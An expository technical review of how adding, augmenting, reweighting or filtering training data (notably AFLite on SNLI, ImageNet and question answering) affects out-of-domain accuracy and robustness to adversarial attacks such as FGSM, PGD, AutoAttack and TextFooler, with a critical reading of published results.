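# How changes to training data affect out-of-domain accuracy and adversarial robustness

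## Two kinds of robustness and four ways to change training data

A machine learning model is robust if it stays accurate on inputs that differ from the ones it learned from. An input may come from a new setting, such as a photograph from another camera or a question about another subject, or an attacker may alter a familiar input slightly to cause a mistake. Many methods for improving robustness change the training data by adding examples, transforming them, reweighting them or removing some of them. Such a change may improve accuracy in new settings, under attack, in both cases or in neither, but for years few researchers measured both. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) observed that work on one kind of robustness left out the other.

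### Accuracy on new domains and under attack

A classifier $f_\theta$ is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that assigns a label to an input $x$, for instance a digit to an image. A loss $\ell$ measures how far its output lies from the true label $y$. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss on the source data, meaning the training set before anyone changes it. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution behind the source data, the aim is

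$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

In-domain accuracy is the share of fresh examples from $\mathcal{D}$ that the trained classifier $f$ labels correctly. Papers on attacks call the same number clean accuracy. Out-of-domain accuracy keeps the task and the labels but draws the examples from another distribution, $\mathcal{D}_e$:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(x)=y)\big], \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_e}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(x)=y)\big].$$

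The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The gap between the two numbers can be large. Classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of black-and-white handwritten digits, correctly classify more than 99% of the matching test set. Gokhale and colleagues report that the classifiers' accuracy is below 75% on coloured digits and on digits from street number plates.

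An attacker, by contrast, starts from an ordinary test example and adds a perturbation $\delta$, choosing the one that raises the loss most within a size limit $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier still labels correctly:

$$\delta_x^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta),y), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(x+\delta_x^*)=y)\big].$$

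The size of the change can be measured in different norms. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel, and an $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, most experiments use an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ in the direction that favors the wrong class, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. An MNIST image has 784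 pixels, so the sum moves by $196m$, although no pixel changes by more than a quarter of its range.

### How an attack finds its perturbation

For a deep network nobody can compute the worst perturbation exactly, so attacks approximate it. The cheapest, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss, and then moves every pixel the full distance $\epsilon$ that way:

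$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x),y)\big).$$

This is one step along a straight line, and it works well only where the loss is close to linear. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted region (the operator $\Pi$ below):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^t),y))\big).$$

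PGD usually starts from a random point inside the limit, and a careful evaluation restarts it several times. Measured accuracy depends a good deal on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) had an accuracy of 87.3% in-domain, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

The difference can be much larger than ten points. A network trained against a one-step attack can lower its loss in two ways. It can become robust, or it can bend the loss surface so sharply around each training point that the gradient there is no longer useful for finding strong perturbations. The attack then produces weak perturbations, and the network appears robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this second outcome, called gradient masking,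 does occur. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on plain FGSM examples and measured 85.18% in-domain accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Starting the training attack from a random point raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%.

The collapse can be sudden. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a fall in accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data, while the network still resisted FGSM. Testing with only a few PGD steps can also mislead, since three-step PGD gave an accuracy of 86% after the collapse. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, note an easily checked warning sign, which is that accuracy under FGSM can rise above in-domain accuracy in such networks. True robust accuracy cannot exceed in-domain accuracy, because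 an attacker can always leave the input unchanged.

AutoAttack is the usual remedy for inflated robustness results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many of these results on PGD's fixed step size and on its standard loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is very confident. They built two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with a loss unaffected by the scale of the network's outputs. AutoAttack combines these with an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation and another that searches at random without gradients. It counts the network as fooled on an example if any of the four attacks succeeds.

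Using a variety of attacks matters because one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests scored 89.48% against one of the four attacks and 0.00% against another. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The network of Mądry and colleagues did fairly well, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since it may miss a perturbation that works, and Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test.

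### Attacks on text

Text has no pixels to nudge. An attacker has to swap, insert or delete something, and a reader can see every change. The limit therefore concerns meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, required that the altered text $X_{\mathrm{adv}}$ change the model's prediction while staying similar enough to the original:

$$F(X_{\mathrm{adv}}) \neq F(X), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\mathrm{adv}},X)\ge\epsilon.$$

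Here $\epsilon$ is a minimum similarity, whereas for images it is a maximum size. Some attacks edit characters, and *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) lists adding, removing, swapping and substituting as the basic edits. Other attacks replace whole words. Newer models still have this weakness, as *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes language models as vulnerable to edits of characters, words and tokens.

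TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues built, is an example of a word-level attack. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion changes the model's confidence in the right label. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms and drops those that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. If one of the remaining synonyms changes the prediction, the attack ends. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews.

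That figure is accuracy on changed inputs, which corresponds directly to robust accuracy. The other common score is the number of times the attack must query the model before it succeeds. A higher number indicates a more robust model only when the texts are of similar length: TextFooler averaged 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 on news articles of about 885. Some experiments skip the search and apply a fixed set of edits to every test input. This takes little compute and makes results easy to compare, but the edits aren't chosen to fool the particular model, so the resulting accuracy is a less strict measure than the formula for robust accuracy implies.

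Many of the "synonyms" used in text attacks also aren't synonyms. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found a valid example in which changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's classification of a review from negative to positive, but they also found that TextFooler had changed a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". Human judges rated TextFooler's edits 3.28 out of 5 for preserving meaning, where 4 meant they agreed that the meaning was preserved. When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on edits to match human judgement, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about four widely used substitution methods. A model's low score under a text attack may therefore mean that the model is fragile or that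 the attack changed the text's meaning.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the model minimises the loss that remains after the attacker has maximised it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

In practice, adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of examples against the current parameters, then updates the parameters on the attacked batch. With $N$ attack steps, training typically takes about $N$ times as long. It also lowers in-domain accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that reached 87.3% after adversarial training could reach 95.2% with ordinary training. Despite these drawbacks, Pan still called adversarial training the most reliable known defence in November 2026.

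Adding random noise to training images improves adversarial robustness much less than training on adversarial examples does. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples lowered that to 17.9%, while training on images with a random $\pm\epsilon$ added to each pixel lowered it only to 86.2%. The 17.9% probably understates the error under stronger attacks, since FGSM takes only one step, but the difference from noise is large. Noise helps so little because random changes in a high-dimensional space almost never align with the few directions that cause errors.

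### Shortcuts and four ways to change the data

Poor accuracy on new domains often comes instead from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the source data but does not define it. Gokhale and colleagues constructed a simple example using points on a plane. Points near the centre have label 0 and points about one unit away have label 1, so distance from the centre defines the label. But a fifth of the 10,000 source points sit in two clusters, one with label 0 on the right and one with label 1 on the left. A classifier can gain accuracy by using left-right position to predict the label. An in-domain test will not reveal this shortcut, because the test points contain the same clusters.

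The most direct approach is to add data. Researchers combine the source data with other datasets for the same task, either collected or generated, and minimise the average loss over the combined data. A shortcut in one dataset may be absent from another, which makes it less useful to the model. According to Gokhale and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that, when several source datasets were available, this simple method beat methods designed specifically for new image domains.

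Data augmentation creates new training examples by modifying existing ones, such as by shifting, rescaling or adding slight noise to an image, or by replacing a word with a synonym. Each new example keeps the original label, so the method depends on knowing which changes leave that label correct. For example, an image of a 6 can be shifted two pixels to the left, but turning it upside down makes it a 9.

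Debiasing keeps the same training examples but changes the loss, the weight of each example or how often each is sampled. One method trains a limited model that can use little besides the shortcut, then makes the main model learn less from examples the limited model already gets right. Another gives more weight to examples with high loss, which requires no prior knowledge of the shortcut. Researchers often judge debiasing by worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any subgroup of the test set.

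Data filtering removes examples by a rule or a score. AFLite, for instance, repeatedly removes the examples that simple classifiers predict most easily, on the plausible theory that these are the most likely to contain shortcuts. But an example can also be easy because it is a clear, typical case of its class, and such filters don't separate these examples from ones with shortcuts.

### Reading the evidence

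Filtering changes both which examples remain and how many. An experiment on filtering therefore needs two comparisons, one with the full source data and one with a random subset the same size as the filtered set. Suppose a model scores 60% out of domain after training on all the data, 50% after training on a random tenth, and 55% after training on a filtered tenth. The filter is five points better than random selection, but training on all the data still gives the best model. Leaving out either comparison would hide one of these results.

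Robust accuracy has to be interpreted alongside in-domain accuracy. An image that a model misclassifies without an attack also counts as wrong under attack, so a model with lower in-domain accuracy will usually have lower robust accuracy too, even if it is no more sensitive to perturbations. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model had 87.14% in-domain and 44.04% robust accuracy, and another had 80.89% and 43.48%. The first had slightly higher robust accuracy, but the attack made it misclassify about 49% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with about 46% for the second.

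With text, too, accuracy on altered inputs needs to be compared with accuracy on the originals. In the three-task study by Gokhale and colleagues, filtering cut a language inference model's accuracy on edited sentences from 79.65% to 64.25%, but accuracy on the unedited sentences fell further, from 89.6% to 62.6%, so the first drop alone is not evidence of a serious loss of robustness.

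## Filtering out easy examples from SNLI and ImageNet

Some of the best-known evidence that a smaller training set can generalise better comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which has 550,152 training pairs. Crowdworkers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, a worker might write that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are chasing a stick, and that the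 pets are sitting on a couch.

Negating something is a quick way to write a false caption, so words like "not" come to predict contradiction, and a model can use them without reading the premise. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, only the hypotheses from SNLI's development set. It labelled 72.0% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.

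### How AFLite chooses what to remove

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, looks for such patterns without anyone having to name them first. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) devised it in *WINOGRANDE* to make a test harder. Their problems ask what a word refers to, for instance whether the trophy or the suitcase is too large when the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase. They ran AFLite on about 47,000 crowdsourced problems and kept 12,282. They also measured how differently the two answers were distributed in RoBERTa's internal representation, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after removing problems at random, and 0.12 after AFLite. Sakaguchi and colleagues then released the roughly 31,000 rejected problems as extra training data. The later paper by Le Bras and colleagues asked whether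 a model generalises better when it never sees the rejected examples.

AFLite first needs a numerical description of each example, called an embedding. For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a random 10% of the training pairs, permanently set those pairs aside, and ran the rest through the trained model. They used the vector from the last layer before the output as each pair's embedding and kept it fixed from then on. AFLite uses only embeddings and labels, so it can also be applied to photographs, questions or digits.

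Filtering proceeds in rounds. Within a round, AFLite splits the remaining examples at random 64 times, each time into a training part of 50,000 and a held-out part with everything else. It fits a linear classifier to each training part, and the classifier predicts the labels of the held-out examples. Every example $i$ thus collects a set of predictions $E(i)$ from classifiers that never saw it. Its predictability score is the share of these that match its label $y_i$:

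$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{|\{\hat y \in E(i) : \hat y = y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}.$$

AFLite then removes up to 10,000 of the highest-scoring examples, all of which must score at least 0.75. It stops when fewer than 10,000 examples reach that threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to a size chosen in advance.

As an invented example, two pairs share the premise "A boy kicks a ball on the beach". The first has the hypothesis "Nobody is outside" and the label contradiction. The second has the hypothesis "The boy is practising for a match" and the label neutral. About 495,000 pairs remain after the warm-up, and each split holds out roughly nine-tenths of them, so each pair gets about 58 predictions in the first round. If 55 of the first pair's 58 predictions are right, it scores 55/58, or 0.95, and is a candidate for removal. If 29 of the second pair's 58 predictions are right, it scores 0.50 and stays.

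AFLite removes the first pair immediately only if its score ranks among the top 10,000. Otherwise, it scores the pair again in the next round, using new classifiers trained on the remaining examples. By then, AFLite may have removed many other pairs containing "nobody", which may weaken the link the classifiers learn between that word and contradiction. The first pair's score could then fall below 0.75, in which case AFLite would keep it. AFLite removes examples slice by slice because scores can change in this way.

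The procedure approximates an ideal that nobody can compute. Le Bras and colleagues define the representation bias $\mathcal{R}$ of a set $S$ as the accuracy that classifiers from a family $\mathcal{M}$ can expect on held-out examples when they use the embeddings $\Phi$. The ideal filter would find the subset of the data $D$, with at least $n$ examples, for which this accuracy is lowest:

$$\underset{S\subset D,\ |S|\ge n}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{R}(\Phi,S,\mathcal{M}).$$

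There are far too many subsets to check every one. But $\mathcal{R}$ is the average predictability score over $S$, so repeatedly removing the highest-scoring examples is a reasonable way to lower it.

### Results on out-of-domain inference tests

Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on three versions of SNLI: all 550,000 pairs, the 182,000 that AFLite kept, and a random subset of the same size as AFLite's. They then tested the models on three other inference datasets without further training.

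The first of these, HANS, comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) and contains sentence pairs on which three crude rules fail. Under the lexical overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail that the doctor paid the actor. Under the subsequence rule, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "the actor danced". Under the constituent rule, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "the artist slept". These rules do well on ordinary data. In MultiNLI, a dataset like SNLI with more varied texts, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it.

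NLI Diagnostics is a handwritten set in four categories: world knowledge, logic, word meaning, and predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom). The Stress tests come from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) and have three parts. Competence tests involve antonyms and numbers, distraction tests append irrelevant truths such as "and true is true", and noise tests add spelling mistakes.

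The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs, on HANS and on the three other categories where filtering lowered the score.

| Test | All 550k | Filtered 182k | Random 182k |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 | 94.1 | 56.6 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 | 46.3 | 19.6 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 | 38.5 | 13.8 |
| Diagnostics, predicate-argument structure | 72.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
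| Stress, distraction | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Stress, noise | 79.8 | 79.5 | 78.6 |

On HANS, training on the filtered set gave accuracy 25 to 38 points higher than training on the random subset, and 6 to 18 points higher than training on the full data, despite using a third as many examples. The subsequence result is the most reliable. On the constituent cases, the filtered model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15.2 points between runs, nearly as large as its 16.8-point gain over the full data. The random subset's 56.6% accuracy on lexical overlap varied about as much, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points.

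Averaged over the other seven categories, accuracy is about the same with and without filtering, because gains on four of them roughly cancel the losses in the table. On those four, RoBERTa trained on the full data scored 51.8% on knowledge, 57.8% on logic, 65.7% on word meaning and 77.9% on the competence tests. Le Bras and colleagues describe models trained on filtered data as matching or exceeding those trained on the full data throughout. That is fair, allowing for variation between runs, but the filtered-data models are clearly better only on HANS. On predicate-argument structure and distraction, even training on the random subset gave slightly higher accuracy than training on the filtered one.

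Filtering barely changed accuracy on the distraction and noise tests, which use fixed edits and are also the closest these experiments come to an attack on text.

A fourth test used Adversarial NLI, a dataset that Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected in three rounds. Crowdworkers saw a short passage and a target label, and kept writing hypotheses until the model got one wrong or they ran out of tries. The model was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the second and third. In one example, the passage says that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, but the model wrongly accepted the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat.

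Here Le Bras and colleagues first trained RoBERTa on full or filtered SNLI and then trained it further on each round's training data. With filtered instead of full SNLI, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third. These results agree with those on HANS but are weaker evidence, because each comes from a single training run and there is no equal-size random subset for comparison. The further training also means that they measure how good a starting point SNLI provides rather than out-of-domain accuracy.

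### Why half of HANS is missing

HANS has 30,000 pairs, and in half of them the hypothesis follows from the premise. Le Bras and colleagues scored their models only on the other half. This is common practice, and *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) explains that models typically get nearly 100% on the entailment cases because the crude rules lead to the right answer there, so only the non-entailment cases are a challenge.

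However, a model can do well on this half of HANS by predicting entailment less often. HANS counts both neutral and contradiction as "not entailed", so a model that never predicted entailment would score 100%. Suppose filtering had led RoBERTa to label 94% of all lexical overlap pairs "not entailed", regardless of their meaning. It would score 94% on the half that Le Bras and colleagues reported and 6% on the half they left out, which averages to 50%, the same as chance.

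Something milder could well have happened. Le Bras and colleagues report that the filtered SNLI has many more neutral pairs than contradictions, although the original has almost equal numbers of each label, and that the sentences in the removed pairs had more words in common. If SNLI resembles MultiNLI, many of those high-overlap pairs were entailments, so the model trained on the filtered data saw fewer cases in which shared words went with entailment. It would then label more HANS pairs as non-entailment, because the sentences in every HANS pair share most of their words, without necessarily having become better at working out who did what to whom.

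The distraction tests are evidence against a general reluctance to predict entailment. They contain all three labels, so such a reluctance should have lowered accuracy by far more than 1.5 points. The model could still be reluctant to predict entailment only for pairs with high overlap. Accuracy on the entailment half of HANS would show how much of the gain this narrower reluctance accounts for.

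### ImageNet-A

Le Bras and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 on a fixed 20% of the images to get embeddings, then ran AFLite until 40% of the dataset was left.

The out-of-domain test was ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built it in *Natural Adversarial Examples* by downloading images from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and discarding those that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, recognised. For example, they started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies. Discarding those ResNet-50 recognised left 8,925, a step to diversify the errors cut these to 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

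EfficientNet-B7 scored 20.6% on it after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on the filtered 40% and 8.5% after training on a random 40%. The smaller EfficientNet-B5 scored 16.5%, 7.2% and 5.9%, respectively.

Models trained on the filtered images generalise better than models trained on the random subset, by one or two points, but worse than models trained on the full data. Le Bras and colleagues' conclusion that filtering improves generalisation therefore holds only for the first comparison. Someone who already has all of ImageNet and filters it this way would lose about half of the model's accuracy on ImageNet-A. That test should have favoured filtering, because AFLite and the makers of ImageNet-A both select images that are hard for a classifier.

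Pretraining may explain part of the difference from SNLI. RoBERTa had learned from a large body of text before it was trained on inference pairs, and Le Bras and colleagues note that pretrained representations let a model do reasonably well with less task data. Their EfficientNets were trained from scratch, so they learned only from the images that AFLite kept.

### The stricter 92,000-example set

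The most quoted number from this work, a fall in accuracy on SNLI from 92% to 62%, comes from a different experiment, in which Le Bras and colleagues wanted to make a harder benchmark. They lowered the stopping threshold and let AFLite run until only 92,000 training pairs were left. They also filtered the development set.

RoBERTa got 62.6% right when trained and tested on the filtered version of SNLI, compared with 92.6% on the original. Because both the training data and the test questions changed, the 62.6% is not an in-domain accuracy and doesn't measure how much a model loses on SNLI when it trains on filtered data. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still got 88.3% with 92,000 random pairs. Filtering in repeated rounds also contributed to the drop. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of pairs in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa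 got 72.1%.

Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% on the full set to 77.8% on the pairs that AFLite kept. Le Bras and colleagues calculated it from the labels that SNLI's annotators gave. Bowman and colleagues had collected five labels for each development pair and treated the majority as correct, so human accuracy here measures how often individual annotators agreed with the majority.

### Shortcuts or merely easy examples

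Le Bras and colleagues present AFLite as a way of removing shortcuts, and they tested this on synthetic data with a planted shortcut. They generated points in two concentric rings, which no straight line can separate, and gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the label. With the rings furthest apart, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 50.7% after filtering, so filtering had removed the planted shortcut. The accuracy of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. With the rings closest together, though, it fell from 83.8% to 70.7%.

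In this set-up a linear classifier can succeed only by using a shortcut, so a high predictability score indicates one. In SNLI, however, the warm-up has already trained RoBERTa on the task, so its embeddings may well contain the real relation between premise and hypothesis, and a linear classifier can use that relation to get the right answer. For example, one pair that AFLite removed can be classified without a shortcut, since the premise describes a man in a green apron who smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles".

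The accuracy figures for the 92,000-example set suggest that AFLite removed both examples with shortcuts in the hypothesis and examples that were genuinely easy. RoBERTa's accuracy from the hypothesis alone fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so filtering removed much of that shortcut. But the gain from also seeing the premise shrank from 20.6 points to 14.1, whereas removing only hypothesis shortcuts should have increased it. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may discard genuinely easy examples.

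The examples that survive filtering may also include bad labels. One surviving pair describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, with the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". It is labelled neutral, though many readers would choose entailment. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to the evaluation sets of four language tasks, using embeddings from each of 18 models in turn. On SNLI and MultiNLI, the two tasks with individual annotators' labels, annotators largely agreed on the pairs removed in the first round. They agreed less on the surviving pairs, and less still when the embeddings came from stronger models. The surviving pairs may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy against a single label can't distinguish these cases.

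Phang and colleagues had two further objections to test sets built this way. The first is that rankings became unstable. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% when the strongest model supplied the embeddings, and at that level a few examples can change the ranking. This is partly to be expected when every model is close to guessing. The second, stronger objection is that almost every model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used that model's own embeddings.

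Le Bras and colleagues' SNLI results show the same effect. RoBERTa beat BERT by 1.3 points on the original data, by 9.6 points when the filter used BERT's embeddings, and by 5.6 points when it used RoBERTa's. The filtered pairs are therefore probably easier for other models of similar strength than RoBERTa's 62.6% accuracy suggests. Adversarial NLI has the same problem because workers wrote its second and third rounds to fool RoBERTa.

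Dataset builders have continued to use similar filters. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) used AFLite to separate easy from difficult examples in a clinical inference dataset, and a simple classifier did worse on the difficult ones. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, rejects and regenerates pairs that a word-count classifier or a stronger inference model labels correctly.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent check of what AFLite removes. It uses TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions in which a model chooses between a true and a false answer. A classifier given only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations, picked out true answers with an AUC of 0.715. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.)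 Namjoo and colleagues then cut the 790 question pairs to 476 in three ways. Random removal left the AUC at 0.715, AFLite lowered it to 0.603, and their own filter, which targets the six features directly, lowered it to 0.528.

AFLite therefore removed about half of the shortcut without being given any information about it. The other filter did better partly because it removes pairs until that same AUC is low enough. Still, when researchers already know the shortcut, a targeted filter removes more of it and leaves the same number of examples.

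Namjoo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the data from their targeted filter, using embeddings from nine language models, and the results resembled those on SNLI. On new questions whose surface cues pointed to the wrong answer, five of the nine were significantly more accurate than when trained on the full data. With embeddings from Llama-3.2-3B, for example, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, while training on random subsets of the same size gave an average of 24.2%. On naturally worded questions, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the nine.

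## Four strategies compared on language inference, question answering and digit recognition

In 2022, Gokhale and colleagues compared filtering with adding data and debiasing. They applied one method of each kind to three tasks and measured accuracy in-domain, out-of-domain and on attacked inputs. Le Bras and colleagues had not made this comparison for AFLite or attacked their models. Filtering raised average out-of-domain accuracy by 4 points on language inference but lowered it by 11.5 points on question answering and 12.3 on digit recognition. Accuracy on attacked inputs fell on all three tasks, and Gokhale and colleagues concluded that filtering harms robustness. Their figures are much weaker evidence for that conclusion than for the out-of-domain losses.

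### Models, datasets and methods

For language inference, Gokhale and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and tested it on HANS, NLI Diagnostics and the Stress tests, all of which Le Bras and colleagues had also used.

The question-answering task was extractive, so the model had to mark the words in a passage that answered a question. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The data came from MRQA, a collection of 12 question-answering datasets. Gokhale and colleagues trained BERT on one of them, Natural Questions, which pairs real search queries with Wikipedia passages. They used six others as out-of-domain tests: DROP, whose questions often need counting or arithmetic; RACE, from English exams; BioASQ, from biomedical research; TextbookQA, from school science books; RelationExtraction, with questions made from templates; and DuoRC, about film plots.

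The digit experiments used DigitNet, a small image classifier trained on 10,000 MNIST images and tested on the other datasets of the Digits benchmark. MNIST-M places MNIST digits over patches of colour photographs, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and SYNTH contains computer-generated digits.

The methods differed from task to task:

| Strategy | Inference | Question answering | Digits |
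|---|---|---|---|
| Additional data | MultiNLI | SQuAD, NewsQA, HotpotQA, SearchQA, TriviaQA | USPS |
| Augmentation | EDA | EDA | M-ADA |
| Debiasing | LMH | Mb-CR | RandConv |
| Filtering | AFLite | adapted AFLite | AFLite |

EDA, short for easy data augmentation, makes new sentences by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, swapping and deleting words at random. On inference it doubled the size of the training set, and on question answering it changed only the question. (In their overview of methods, Gokhale and colleagues list a question generator for this task, but their description of the experiment specifies EDA, which also fits the results better.)

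M-ADA is closely related to adversarial training because it searches for changes to the training images that raise the network's loss, then trains on the changed images. RandConv passes each image through a layer with random weights, which scrambles colours and textures but leaves the digit's shape mostly intact. A penalty discourages the network from giving different predictions for different versions of the same image. Gokhale and colleagues class RandConv as debiasing because it makes the network rely less on background, texture and colour, but it is equally a form of augmentation, since the network trains on transformed images that keep their labels.

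Mb-CR and LMH are both debiasing methods of the kind that first trains limited models on known shortcuts.

### Filtering questions by hiding them

AFLite expects a fixed set of labels, but the answer to a question can be any stretch of a passage. Gokhale and colleagues therefore replaced most of the procedure for question answering. They split the training examples into ten parts and trained ten models, each on nine of the parts. Each model then answered the examples in the part it had not seen, using the passage without the question. The score for an example was the overlap between the predicted and the reference answer,

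$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the predicted words that belong to the reference answer and $R$ is the share of the reference answer's words that the model found. Gokhale and colleagues kept the 10% of examples with the lowest scores.

In an invented example, a passage about a bridge contains a single date, the question is "When did the bridge open?" and the answer is "in May 1937". A model that isn't given the question might still predict "May 1937", because so many questions are about dates. Both predicted words are right, so $P$ is 1, and they cover two of the three reference words, so $R$ is 2/3. The score is 0.8, so the filter would almost certainly remove the example.

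This filter has a clearer target than the original AFLite. A model given only the passage can answer correctly only by luck or by using some regularity in the passages, whereas AFLite's classifiers may also succeed because an example is easy. However, most passages contain many possible answers, and a wrong guess that shares no words with the right one scores zero. Probably far more than a tenth of the examples score zero, which would make the choice among them arbitrary. The filter also tends to keep mislabelled examples, since a wrong reference answer is hard to guess from the passage.

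### A linear classifier on two circles

Before turning to real data, Gokhale and colleagues tried three of the strategies on their artificial points, where distance from the centre defines the label and two clusters create a left-right shortcut. They added a second set of points, added copies of the original points with Gaussian noise, or used AFLite to cut the 10,000 points to 1,000. AFLite removed every point in the two clusters, as a filter against shortcuts should, but out-of-domain accuracy and accuracy under PGD both fell substantially.

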